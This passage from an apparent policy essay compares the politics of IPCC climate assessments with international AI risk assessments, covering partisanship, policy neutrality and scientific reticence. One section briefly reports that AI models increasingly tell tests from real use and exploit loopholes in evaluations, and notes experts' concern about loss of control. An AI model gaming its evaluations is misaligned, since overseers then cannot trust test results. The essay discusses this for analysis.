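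Voters may also be less likely to split by party over AI risk than they were over climate change. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than said the same of foreign competition or illegal immigration. A Republican who fears losing a job to AI has a personal reason to distrust reassurance from either party.

### Companies that warn about their own product

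Fossil fuel companies had a common interest in disputing climate science, and the oil and gas industry gave a growing share of its campaign money to Republicans. The AI industry is divided, and several of its leaders have publicly warned of catastrophe. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes strict state rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. Both groups back Republicans and Democrats.

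This makes organised denial harder, because critics can quote the companies themselves. But the executives are poor messengers: in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The executives' position could also change if regulation began to cost them serious money. Exxon's scientists projected global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, but the company later funded groups that cast doubt on it.

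Republican politicians are divided as well. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Bernie Sanders both want the federal government to act on AI. Gold described the White House and its allies as "lonely" in insisting that AI development speed up without government rules.

That division could close quickly. In 2008 the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, promised to cap greenhouse gas emissions, and the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich joined the Democrat Nancy Pelosi in a television advertisement calling for action on climate. Two years later Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who had accepted the science and proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary by more than 40 points. His vote for the 2008 bank rescue also hurt him, but other Republicans could see that his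 climate position had not helped.

### The new Congress

Democrats will take over the majority in January 2027, and Chamber of Progress, a technology coalition, has already asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, but committees can summon officials and demand documents without either. They could ask for the government testing centre's unpublished evaluations of American models, which would help the international assessors if the committees made them public.

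The change could also lead Democrats to turn AI hearings into a case against Trump, which would give Republican voters a reason to treat the danger as a Democratic talking point. Republicans made the opposite mistake after 1994, when they used their new majority to change which climate scientists Congress heard from. Working with Ted Budd, the Republican senator who asked the White House to let the testing centre publish, could help Democrats keep the hearings from becoming partisan.

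Voters don't yet consistently favor either party on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September found Republicans with a small lead on the issue (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac poll found Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

### How to recognise a lasting divide

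Pollsters could provide better evidence by asking the same question for several years, including after Trump leaves office. Republicans' worry about AI faded after their party won the White House. If it returns under a Democratic president, voters are reacting to who is in power. If the gap between the parties stays the same, views on AI have become part of party identity, as views on climate have.

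Gallup asks whether the news exaggerates global warming, and a similar question about AI would be useful. People who disagree about the danger of AI can support the same regulation for different reasons, but they would find it hard to agree on whether the news exaggerates that danger. A large party gap in trust in AI researchers would be a worse sign for the assessments than a gap over any particular law.

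McCright and Dunlap found that more educated Democrats worried more about climate change, while education made little difference to Republicans' concern or even reduced it. People who follow politics closely hear more from their party's leaders, so the same pattern on AI would suggest that voters were learning their opinions from politicians. Among politicians, the clearest sign that AI risk was becoming partisan would be Republicans losing primaries because they had supported AI safeguards.

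## Does refusing to recommend policies protect an assessment?

If voters take their views on AI risk from politicians, the people who assess that risk have a reason to stay out of policy arguments. The IPCC made this a rule in the 1990s, and both international AI assessments have adopted it. The rule is meant to let a government reject a policy without also having to reject the science.

### Turning "must" into "if"

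The IPCC's governing principles require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", though they may deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies (IPCC, 1998, para. 2). The better-known wording comes from the panel's descriptions of itself. In February 2010, while critics were attacking its false claim about Himalayan glaciers, the IPCC (2010) gave its goal as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" information. By 2013 it was calling its work "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, a scholarly chapter on the rule, opens by quoting that description.

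Authors can leave out policy recommendations, but being neutral is much harder because they must also choose and arrange their facts without favouring any policy.

The sentence "Global emissions must fall by half by 2030" implies a goal without stating it. An IPCC author would make the goal a condition, writing that if governments want to limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions need to fall by about 48% between 2019 and 2030. That figure comes from the scenarios in the panel's sixth assessment, and the equivalent for a 2°C limit is about 22%. The climate science is the same in both cases, and the figures differ because the goals do. A government that finds both goals too expensive can still accept both figures.

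The same method works for AI. Suppose someone writes that governments must not rely on the tests companies run before releasing a model. Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. An assessment can drop the instruction and say that if a government wants to discover dangerous capabilities before the public gets a model, pre-release tests may miss some of them. The government can then order outside tests, monitor models after release or accept the risk.

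But conditional statements have more force in climate policy than in AI policy, because nearly every government accepted a temperature goal in the Paris Agreement. No treaty sets a limit on AI risk. Maria Ressa, co-chair of the UN panel, told reporters in July 2026 that developers had begun to restrict models above certain risk thresholds, but that each company defined its own, according to a United Nations transcript. Anyone assessing AI risk therefore has to choose the goal in a conditional statement, and governments can ignore a conclusion that depends on a goal they never adopted.

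### Who chooses the options?

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for scientists in *The Honest Broker* (2007), using the example of a visitor who asks where to eat. An "issue advocate" sends the visitor to one restaurant. An "honest broker" lists all the restaurants nearby and lets the visitor choose. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions, such as which place is closest, and a "pure scientist" hands over research on nutrition. Pielke was especially critical of "stealth" advocates, who claim to report only the science while using it to push one policy.

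Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who co-chaired the IPCC's work on cutting emissions for its fifth assessment, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch developed a more ambitious version of the honest broker in 2015. They compared assessors to mapmakers. Assessors lay out several routes to a goal, with the costs, side effects and uncertainties of each, and politicians choose among them. One route to limiting warming to 2°C might depend on nuclear power and another on growing crops for fuel, which takes land from food. They accepted that facts and values are entangled, and argued that people may reasonably change their goal once they see what reaching it would involve, so an assessment of only the means to a fixed goal would leave out part of the decision.

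The philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown argued that the experts who write an IPCC assessment make many political choices before anyone sees it. Nobody can examine every policy option, so someone has to decide which ones to model and which harms to count. These decisions are too numerous and too technical to hand back to ministers. Havstad and Brown concluded that the IPCC's claim to be neutral was seriously misleading.

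Much can depend on such a choice, as with the discount rate economists use to reduce the value of future costs and benefits. At 1% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about $370 today, while at 5% it counts as less than $8. The choice of rate rests partly on a moral view about what people owe to later generations, and a route that looks worth its cost at 1% can look wasteful at 5%. Authors can print results for both rates, but not for every assumption in a model.

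The International AI Safety Report involves similar choices. The 2026 edition's chapter on managing risks has sections on company practices, technical safeguards, models that anyone can download and society's resilience, but none on slowing or pausing development. The report recommends no policies, but its writers still had to decide whether to cover a pause, and leaving it out makes it look like a less serious option than including it would have.

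Havstad and Brown are right that no assessment can be neutral in its effects. Assessors can still decline to tell governments what to do and explain how they chose the options. That is a more modest promise than neutrality, but outsiders can check whether assessors keep it.

### The figures that governments removed in 2014

The figures left out of the IPCC's 2014 summary on cutting emissions are a good test of the rule against recommending policies, because nobody had seriously disputed the numbers. The draft grouped countries into the World Bank's four income categories. Most of the recent growth in emissions had come from upper-middle-income countries, which included China.

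The UN climate convention instead sets apart a 1992 list of developed countries, which had heavier duties than the rest. China was not on the list, so it was grouped with countries as poor as Malawi. Governments were due to agree on a new treaty in Paris in 2015, and a prominent chart grouping countries by income could have strengthened the case for asking more of China and other fast-growing economies. Several developing countries objected, and the figures were removed from the summary.

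John Broome, an Oxford moral philosopher who helped write the volume, described the meeting in the London Review of Books. In his account, delegates considered both whether a sentence was true and how other governments might use it in the coming negotiations.

People who had worked on the volume then disagreed in the journal Science about what had gone wrong. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi regretted the loss of the figures and wanted researchers to develop better ways of categorising countries. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha stressed that the way authors present data has political implications even when the data are sound.

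Both groups had a point. A ban on recommendations could not settle their dispute, because the summary recommended nothing with or without the figures. Removing the figures did not make the summary neutral either, since their removal suited the governments that wanted to keep the old division. Printing the emissions under both groupings would have been fairer than leaving out the income groups.

### Does advocacy cost scientists their credibility?

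Many scientists avoid recommending policies because they expect the public to trust them less if they do. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this in an experiment published in 2017. The sample was 1,235 Americans, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Each read a biography of a fictional scientist and one of six Facebook posts attributed to him. In the mildest, he reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million. In the strongest, he called for a specific policy, such as limiting emissions from coal plants. His credibility fell slightly when he called for more nuclear power stations, but not after any of the other posts, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*.

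The nuclear result suggests that people react more to which policy a scientist supports than to whether the scientist supports one. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) examined this with 2,453 American adults, who read an opinion article by the same Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In some versions he only described the danger, while in others he also proposed a law to warn the public or a stricter law requiring action. Participants then rated his credibility on an eight-point scale.

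On flu, proposing compulsory yearly vaccination lowered Wilson's score by 0.38 points compared with giving information alone. On climate change, proposing the law to warn the public raised his score by 0.29 points, and proposing the stricter law made almost no difference. The effects are small, and a programming error misaligned the labels on the scale, though it apparently affected every group alike.

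Averages can hide a loss of trust among people who were already doubtful. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in the Netherlands in which 996 people read an article about replacing garden paving with plants. On average, readers found the author slightly more credible when he urged them to do it. But those with little concern about climate change tended to find him less credible, while more concerned readers found him more so. The difference was small, and garden paving is much less divisive than AI regulation.

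Protesting may damage a scientist's credibility more than giving policy advice does. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, asked 2,856 Americans about protests over oil and gas drilling. Respondents found a scientist who joined a protest as credible as one who only endorsed it, though joining did not increase support for the protesters' policy. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, pointed out that this study did not include a scientist who stayed out of the protests altogether. They added that comparison in two experiments with 491 and 636 Americans. Participants saw activist scientists as somewhat less competent and more hypocritical, and they also trusted the scientist's field less when the scientist had engaged in civil disobedience.

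Party loyalty has some much larger effects. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) showed 1,700 Americans profiles of fictional academics with posts based on real ones. Participants rated strongly Republican academics 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic academics 11% less credible. In another test, Republicans gave lower ratings to economists who merely shared research that did not fit Republican views, so a scientist can lose part of an audience without recommending anything.

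A 2023 experiment is more relevant to official panels because it tested trust in an institution. Some participants learned that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. According to Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, Trump supporters then trusted Nature much less and were less likely to request its articles about vaccines, while Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. Endorsing a candidate is far more partisan than recommending safety tests, so a panel would probably lose less trust by giving policy advice.

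Surveys show that many people want scientists to recommend policies. Van Sebille and colleagues cite research from 2021 in which 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans said climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies. Thürmer and colleagues cite a global survey in which 54% supported advocacy by scientists and 20% opposed it. They also cite an American survey in which 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates. People on the right also trusted climate scientists less than people on the left did in a 26-country study, especially in wealthy democracies and English-speaking countries, according to Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Global Study Finds Trust in Climate Scientists Split Across Political Spectrum*.

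*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists*, a 2026 review by Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, examined research on how advocacy affects scientists' credibility. It found no consistent evidence of benefit or harm, and most of the effects were modest, according to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*. The fear that any recommendation will ruin a scientist's reputation therefore looks exaggerated. But most of the experiments measured how the public reacted to one encounter with an invented scientist. None tested how a minister reacts when the well-known chair of an official assessment campaigns for a law.

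### Bengio's two roles

When Bengio and Ressa presented the UN panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a reporter asked why they had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio said recommendations would make their work "very politicized" and "pollute our ability" to provide evidence, according to the UN transcript. Ressa said avoiding recommendations made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

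Another reporter objected that the IPCC had spent decades explaining the science without success. Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different kinds of things and that mixing them distorts the truth, citing the wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example. The UN had therefore left policy to the Global Dialogue. But he added that he and Ressa were both active in policy discussions outside the panel.

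The co-chairs came close to giving advice even at that briefing. Ressa said the most urgent governance change was to regulate the systems that persuade and manipulate people, instead of policing individual pieces of content. She called this the report's "strongest directional claim". An official whose government relies on content moderation could reasonably take it as a recommendation.

Twelve weeks later, Bengio told the UN Security Council that "we must act now", in a speech he published on 23 September as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He wanted governments to require liability insurance and to license frontier AI as they license medicines, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and deploy, and to report all security incidents. He accused a handful of companies and countries of "taking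 reckless risks with humanity's fate". He did not mention the UN panel or the International AI Safety Report.

There is a good case for letting Bengio do both. He has spent years weighing the evidence, so governments have reason to want his opinion, and if he kept quiet they would hear more from companies with money at stake. He also advocates openly, telling the Security Council exactly which laws he wants, so Pielke's criticism of stealth advocates does not apply to him. The experiments suggest that most of the public would not trust him much less for his advocacy.

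The case against depends on how much control Bengio has over the text. On the UN panel he is one of 40 members, so his colleagues can challenge a sentence that reflects his politics more than the evidence. But he has the final say over the International AI Safety Report. A sceptic who knows he wants licensing may wonder whether that influenced the wording of a passage on the weakness of voluntary safeguards. Bengio also founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI that is safe by design, and he asked the council to cooperate on such research. The report lists this affiliation, and there is no sign that it has affected the text, but critics can still raise it.

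The IPCC has had a similar problem. In 2009 its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, said that he could not take a position as chair because the panel made no recommendations, but that he personally supported reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to 350 parts per million, a target popular with campaigners. The following year the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the panel. It warned that "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility" and recommended guidelines on who could speak for the IPCC and how. Later research does not support the claim that advocacy always hurts credibility, but most of it concerns individual scientists who do not speak for a panel.

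Bengio's double role is therefore easier to defend at the UN panel than at the International AI Safety Report. The people most likely to hold the speech against him already oppose regulation, and they include the American officials whom the assessments have the most trouble reaching. Those officials had warned the UN against trying to regulate AI, and the panel's co-chair has now asked governments to regulate it.

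### Did neutrality win over a hostile government?

The speech cannot explain the American opposition, because the United States had already voted against the UN panel's members, declined to back the International AI Safety Report and ordered its own withdrawal from the IPCC. None of the three recommends policies. If avoiding recommendations could win over a hostile government, at least one of them should have received more American support.

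Neutrality may still have prevented something worse. American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 report and attended the Global Dialogue in Geneva, which would have been more awkward if the authors had called for licences. China, India, Saudi Arabia and the European Union all nominated advisers to that edition, although they regulate AI in very different ways. A recommendation would have forced each to support it, oppose it or explain why it was still taking part. Neutrality also makes it easier for the authors to agree. The UN panel's members come from 37 countries, according to Ressa, and could hardly have agreed on a common AI policy within a few months of their appointment.

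A 2008 law requires Britain's Climate Change Committee to advise ministers on limits for national emissions. Labour and Conservative governments both adopted limits on its advice for more than a decade, but in October 2025 the Conservatives, by then in opposition, promised to repeal the law. The committee's open recommendations did not prevent cross-party support while both parties wanted to cut emissions. An international panel could not expect the same treatment, though, because the committee has advised only one country, under a law that Parliament passed almost unanimously.

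The UN panel's rule against recommending policies will soon get a harder test. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel plans a brief on how well existing ways of governing AI have worked. If the evidence shows that voluntary promises by companies fail where binding rules succeed, the panel can say that binding rules work better if a government wants fewer dangerous incidents. A government that opposes regulation will probably treat that as a recommendation anyway.

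## Do scientists accused of alarmism understate the risk?

Authors can shade a finding even when they recommend no policy. Those whom critics have called alarmists for years are safest choosing the mildest wording they can defend, and no rule on policy neutrality forbids it. Since 2007, several researchers have argued that climate scientists tend to understate the risk, although opponents of climate policy often accuse them of exaggerating to win money and attention. If these researchers are right, people labeled "doomers" for writing about AI may be understating its risks too.

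### From reticence to seepage

James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, called the problem "scientific reticence". In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) recalls testifying in a lawsuit that car makers had brought against California's air regulator. He had said that unchecked emissions would probably raise the sea by more than a metre this century. The car makers' lawyer challenged him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed. Hansen could not do so on the spot, although private conversations had convinced him that specialists were deeply worried.

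Hansen suspected that scientists were rewarded for caution. After the glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disintegrate, Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called the warning alarmist as more authoritative. Researchers who played down the danger also seemed to him more successful at getting grants. After his team published a paper on warming in 1981, the Energy Department reversed a decision to fund the team. Hansen admitted he couldn't prove any of this. His best evidence was a journalist's account of a conference in the late 1980s, where participants said most of them would agree in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming had probably begun. They were uneasy that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves".

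In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) gave the tendency another name, "erring on the side of least drama", and traced it mainly to the values of science itself. Scientists admire restraint, so they ask for more evidence for a startling result than for a dull one. Many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, although no industry had a stake in the question. Attacks from outside add to this existing caution.

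Their interviews include some direct testimony. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and the Washington Times accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the interviewers that scientists' best guesses about future climate were often more pessimistic than those in the IPCC's reports. Neil Harris, who had contributed to two of those reports, thought the attacks on Ben Santer in 1996 had made later authors more careful. These recollections show that some insiders noticed the effect, but they don't establish how large it was.

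In a later version of the argument, Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Seepage* that opponents' talking points can influence scientists' work even when scientists reject them. They drew on known psychological effects: people stereotyped as alarmists may try not to sound alarmist, a loud minority can make the majority feel outnumbered, and most people underestimate how much persuasion affects them.

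Their example was the supposed "pause" in global warming after 1998. In a summary on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World, Stephan Lewandowsky wrote that leading journals had devoted special issues to this slow period, while earlier periods of unusually fast warming had received no similar attention. Richard Betts of the UK Met Office disagreed, in an exchange reproduced in *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"* on the same blog. He said that scientists had long studied short-term variation, and that the fast warming after 1992 had an obvious cause, the fading of the cooling from the Mount Pinatubo eruption. Lewandowsky replied that he meant the whole period from 1992 to 2007, which the eruption could not explain.

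Even if Lewandowsky is right, he has shown only that critics influenced what scientists studied and what they called it, not that scientists understated the warming. He accepts that all the research on the "pause" confirmed that warming was continuing. Andrew Dessler, who later helped lead the rebuttal of the Energy Department's climate report, came closer to admitting understatement when he said he couldn't help thinking that attacks caused him to "water down what I say".

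### What an uneven penalty does to an honest estimate

A short calculation shows how an author could understate a risk without lying. Suppose the author must publish a single figure, *r*, for sea-level rise by 2100. The author will suffer a penalty of *a*, in ridicule or lost grants, for each centimetre by which the figure is too high, and a penalty of *b* for each centimetre by which it is too low. Let *F(r)* be the probability the author assigns to the true rise being below *r*.

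Raising the figure by a centimetre adds *a* to the penalty if the truth is lower and saves *b* if the truth is higher. The author does best by raising it until the two effects balance:

*a* × *F(r)* = *b* × (1 − *F(r)*), which gives *F(r)* = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If the penalties are equal, the author publishes the median, which is as likely to be too high as too low. If the penalty for overstating is three times the penalty for understating (*a* = 3, *b* = 1), the author publishes the 25th percentile, a figure he or she believes has a 75% chance of being too low.

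An author who considers every rise between 20 and 100 cm equally likely would have a median estimate of 60 cm but would print 40 cm, because that cuts the expected penalty from 40 to 30. If the author could narrow the range to between 50 and 70 cm, the same penalties would lead to a figure of 55 cm, only 5 cm below the median. An uneven penalty therefore distorts an estimate more when the author is more uncertain.

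Critics who say that alarm attracts funding are in effect claiming that *b* is larger than *a*. If they are right, the same formula implies that authors would print figures above their median. The formula can't show who is right, but past projections can at least show whether the errors tended to be too high or too low.

### The missing ice

Sea level is the strongest case for reticence. Ice sheets lose ice by melting at the surface and by sliding into the sea, and by the early 2000s satellites showed parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than the models had simulated. The authors of the IPCC's fourth assessment, published in 2007, had at least four options, according to Brysse and colleagues:

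- use the unreliable models and explain their limits
- print several rough estimates and say how credible each was
- describe their total as a probable lower bound
- leave out any future acceleration in the flow of ice

They chose the last option and projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100. They disclosed the omission in the text. Several authors later defended the choice as the best available, and Hansen quotes one of them, Richard Alley, as saying that "we don't know enough to give an answer". But readers tend to treat a missing term as zero. Newspapers reported that the IPCC had reduced its projections. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres.

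RealClimate (2019), a blog written by climate scientists, was unconvinced that fear of drama explains such cases. It argued that they show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. On that view, scientists left out the ice flow in 2007 because they couldn't calculate it. That is plausible, and it would mean that scientists also leave out reassuring processes when they can't model them. But it doesn't fully explain the 2007 choice, because they could have called the total a lower bound without a new model.

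Observations suggest that the bias was real but did not last. *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012) found that sea level had risen about 60% faster than the central projections of the third and fourth assessments. The second assessment, from the mid-1990s, was more accurate. It projected a rise of almost 8 cm over 30 years, and the sea rose 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. This accuracy was partly luck, because the assessment underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm and so must have overestimated something else.

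The fifth assessment did include an allowance for faster ice flow. Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* reports that the assessment's projections agreed with satellite measurements, within the stated margin of error, across 96% of the ocean's area, and tended to overestimate the rise from added water. Fifteen years is a short test, but if the scientists had simply been afraid of drama, their figures would have been expected to stay low.

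Scientists who speak out are not necessarily more accurate, and Hansen's own alternative has not held up well so far. As an illustration, he supposed that ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that this contribution would double every decade, adding up to about five metres this century. Satellite surveys put the combined loss from Greenland and Antarctica at about 1 mm a year in the late 2010s, roughly half of what his doubling required. He had said he could not prove the doubling time, and ice loss could still accelerate.

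### Accurate warming, exaggerated emissions

Projections of global temperature show much less sign of understatement. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched it, and 14 did once the researchers adjusted for differences between assumed and actual emissions. This fits the calculation above, since scientists understand warming better than they understand ice sheets and so have less room to understate it.

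| Projection | Expected | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level, second assessment | Almost 8 cm in 30 years | 9 cm | Slightly low |
| Sea level, third assessment | Less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year, 1993–2006 | Low |
| Regional sea level, fifth assessment | A range for each region from 2007 | Within the margin over 96% of the ocean | No consistent direction |
| Warming, third and fourth assessments | Best estimates up to 2011 | Good agreement | None clear |
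| Warming, 17 projections from 1970–2007 | Varied | 10 matched, or 14 after adjusting for emissions | Mostly small |

Some newer climate models project more warming than other evidence supports. The sixth assessment therefore used observed temperatures to adjust the results instead of simply averaging the models.

The clearest overstatement came from the highest emissions scenario, RCP8.5, which American officials now want to label "implausible" in the National Climate Assessment. In it, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use increases fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that its designers chose it from near the 90th percentile of the available scenarios that assumed no new climate policy. Many people nevertheless presented it as "business as usual". It leads to about 4.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with about 3.5°C for the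 average scenario without new policy, so describing it as the expected future overstated the warming by about a degree.

Under the formula, using the 90th percentile as a central estimate would imply that scientists considered understatement nine times as bad as overstatement. Hausfather and colleagues instead attribute the error to a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The direction of a mistake is therefore not enough to infer a motive, and that applies to the low sea-level figures too.

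In April 2026, the researchers who design scenarios for climate models dropped this one. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) judged such high emissions implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends, though they acknowledged that plausibility is "a subjective judgment". Hausfather and colleagues estimate that the new middle scenario leads to 2.8°C of warming, with about a 2% chance of 4°C or more.

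In May, Donald Trump used the correction to claim that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC replied that the paper was not its own and that it does not own the scenarios it assesses. In December, *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'* (Yandell, 2026) corrected him again after he claimed that a UN group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science. No president has attacked the IPCC for projecting too little sea-level rise. Scientists have criticised it for that, but in journals, where the penalty is much milder. This is reasonable evidence that overstating risk brings a harsher penalty than understating it, at least in the United States, although scientists' estimates have not always followed that incentive.

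Reticence might also affect which outcomes an assessment discusses. In *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, Jehn and colleagues (2022) used software to count the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports. Mentions were split roughly equally between warming above and below 2°C in the first four assessments, but only 14% were above 2°C in the sixth. The count is crude because some of the temperatures refer to local changes or other quantities.

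The 2015 Paris Agreement probably explains most of the shift. Governments had adopted goals of 1.5°C and 2°C and wanted to know about those levels of warming. The scientists were answering their readers' questions, not hiding their own fears. But the effect on a reader preparing for a bad outcome may be similar, since most of the temperatures in the sixth assessment are below the warming that current policies will likely bring.

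### How the AI reports word what they don't know

Authors writing about AI have far fewer past projections to learn from. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

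For example, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. By contrast, scientists usually put the burden of proof on those who claim a risk exists, and Brysse and colleagues note that standard statistical methods guard more carefully against false alarms than against missed effects. An assessor who applied the usual standard here might report that nobody has shown that a novice can build a biological weapon with AI. That would be true but of little help to a minister who has to decide before anyone knows whether a novice can.

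Errors also have different consequences for the minister than for the author. A government preparing for an epidemic may want to plan for an outcome with only a 10% chance of being exceeded. If the author has published the 25th percentile without saying so, the minister can't work out the planning figure from it. Publishing a range with probabilities would give both of them what they want.

IPCC authors use defined terms to express uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and a separate scale expresses confidence in the evidence. The International AI Safety Report relies on looser rules. Its first edition set conditions for the research it would use, such as a clear description of methods and limitations. It said that where experts had not reached a consensus, it would often describe the state of understanding rather than offer a confident view.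 This is honest about disagreement, but it leaves readers to guess how much weight to give words like "some" and "plausible".

The 2026 edition reports that some experts consider loss of control "sufficiently likely" to deserve attention. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred could accept that phrase, and so could someone who puts it at one in two. When many authors have to agree, they tend to settle on a claim weak enough for all of them, even if none of them fears criticism. The effect is much the same as choosing a low percentile.

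A range of numerical estimates would show the disagreement among experts without resolving it, though false precision could mislead readers more than a vague word. The 2026 edition took a step toward numerical estimates by using work from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects explicit forecasts that people can later check.

### Half an hour

One statement in the 2026 edition is precise enough to check already. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that AI agents could "reliably complete" some coding tasks that take a person about 30 minutes. A year earlier, the limit was under 10 minutes.

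The figure matches measurements by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks and then has models attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and uses the curve to estimate the task length at which the model should succeed 50% or 80% of the time. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, that length was more than two hours at 50% but only about 25 minutes at 80%.

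The report's half-hour statement was accurate at 80% reliability for the models that METR had tested by late 2025, although the word "reliably" was, if anything, generous for a system that fails one time in five. The statement appears to understate AI's abilities by a factor of four or more when compared with METR's more widely quoted figures, which are for 50% reliability.

The statement was out of date within weeks of the report's publication, when METR estimated the 80% figure at roughly an hour for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. By May, models could complete the British institute's simulated network attack, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. That test did not measure the same thing as METR's, but it leaves little doubt that half an hour was far too low by then.

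This was publication lag rather than reticence, because the writers could not have used measurements that did not yet exist. The two are easy to confuse, since an old figure for a rising quantity is always too low. By the report's numbers, task length had at least tripled in a year. At that pace, a figure is too low by a factor of about 1.7 after six months and three after twelve. Printing the measurement date and growth rate beside the figure would let readers correct for the lag themselves.

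Telling the two apart requires comparing the text with what its authors could have known when they finished writing. Lag only partly explains the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range. Papers with new methods for estimating ice loss missed the deadline, but Brysse and colleagues say that some of the findings had reached the writing team anyway. The AI report's milder summary of expert opinion on loss of control is also hard to attribute to lag, because the more worrying evidence was in the same edition. Ordinary editing could explain the milder summary, though.

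The penalties for people who write about AI probably differ by subject. Anyone who understates what models can do will look out of touch within months, so they gain little by giving a low figure. But those who warn about losing control of AI risk mockery every year that passes without a disaster, while nobody can show that a milder warning understated the risk until a disaster happens. If so, reticence should appear in the passages on catastrophe but not in the measurements of capability. The 2026 edition fits that pattern, but one figure and one passage are weak evidence.

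A secret ballot, like the one those conference participants imagined in the 1980s, would be a better test. Before drafting began, each author could privately estimate the probability of the worst outcomes, and someone outside the team could later compare the estimates with the published wording. If the typical estimate was well above anything a reader would infer from the text, the authors understated the risk as they saw it.

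## Does presenting a risk as a security threat or through side benefits protect its assessment?

Authors can change how they present their findings without softening them or recommending policies. Communication researchers call this framing, which means stressing one true aspect of a subject over others. A report on climate change can lead with melting ice, flooded naval bases or the cleaner air from burning less coal. A report on AI can lead with an accident or a hostile hacker.

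People recommend presenting a risk as a security threat or through side benefits for two reasons that are easy to confuse: to win public support for a policy, and to keep an assessment funded, staffed and published under a hostile government. Most of the research concerns public support. A framing that raises public support by a few points could fail to persuade the official who decides whether to cancel a contract, and a general could be persuaded to defend a research budget by a framing that doesn't interest the public.

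### What framing does to public opinion on climate

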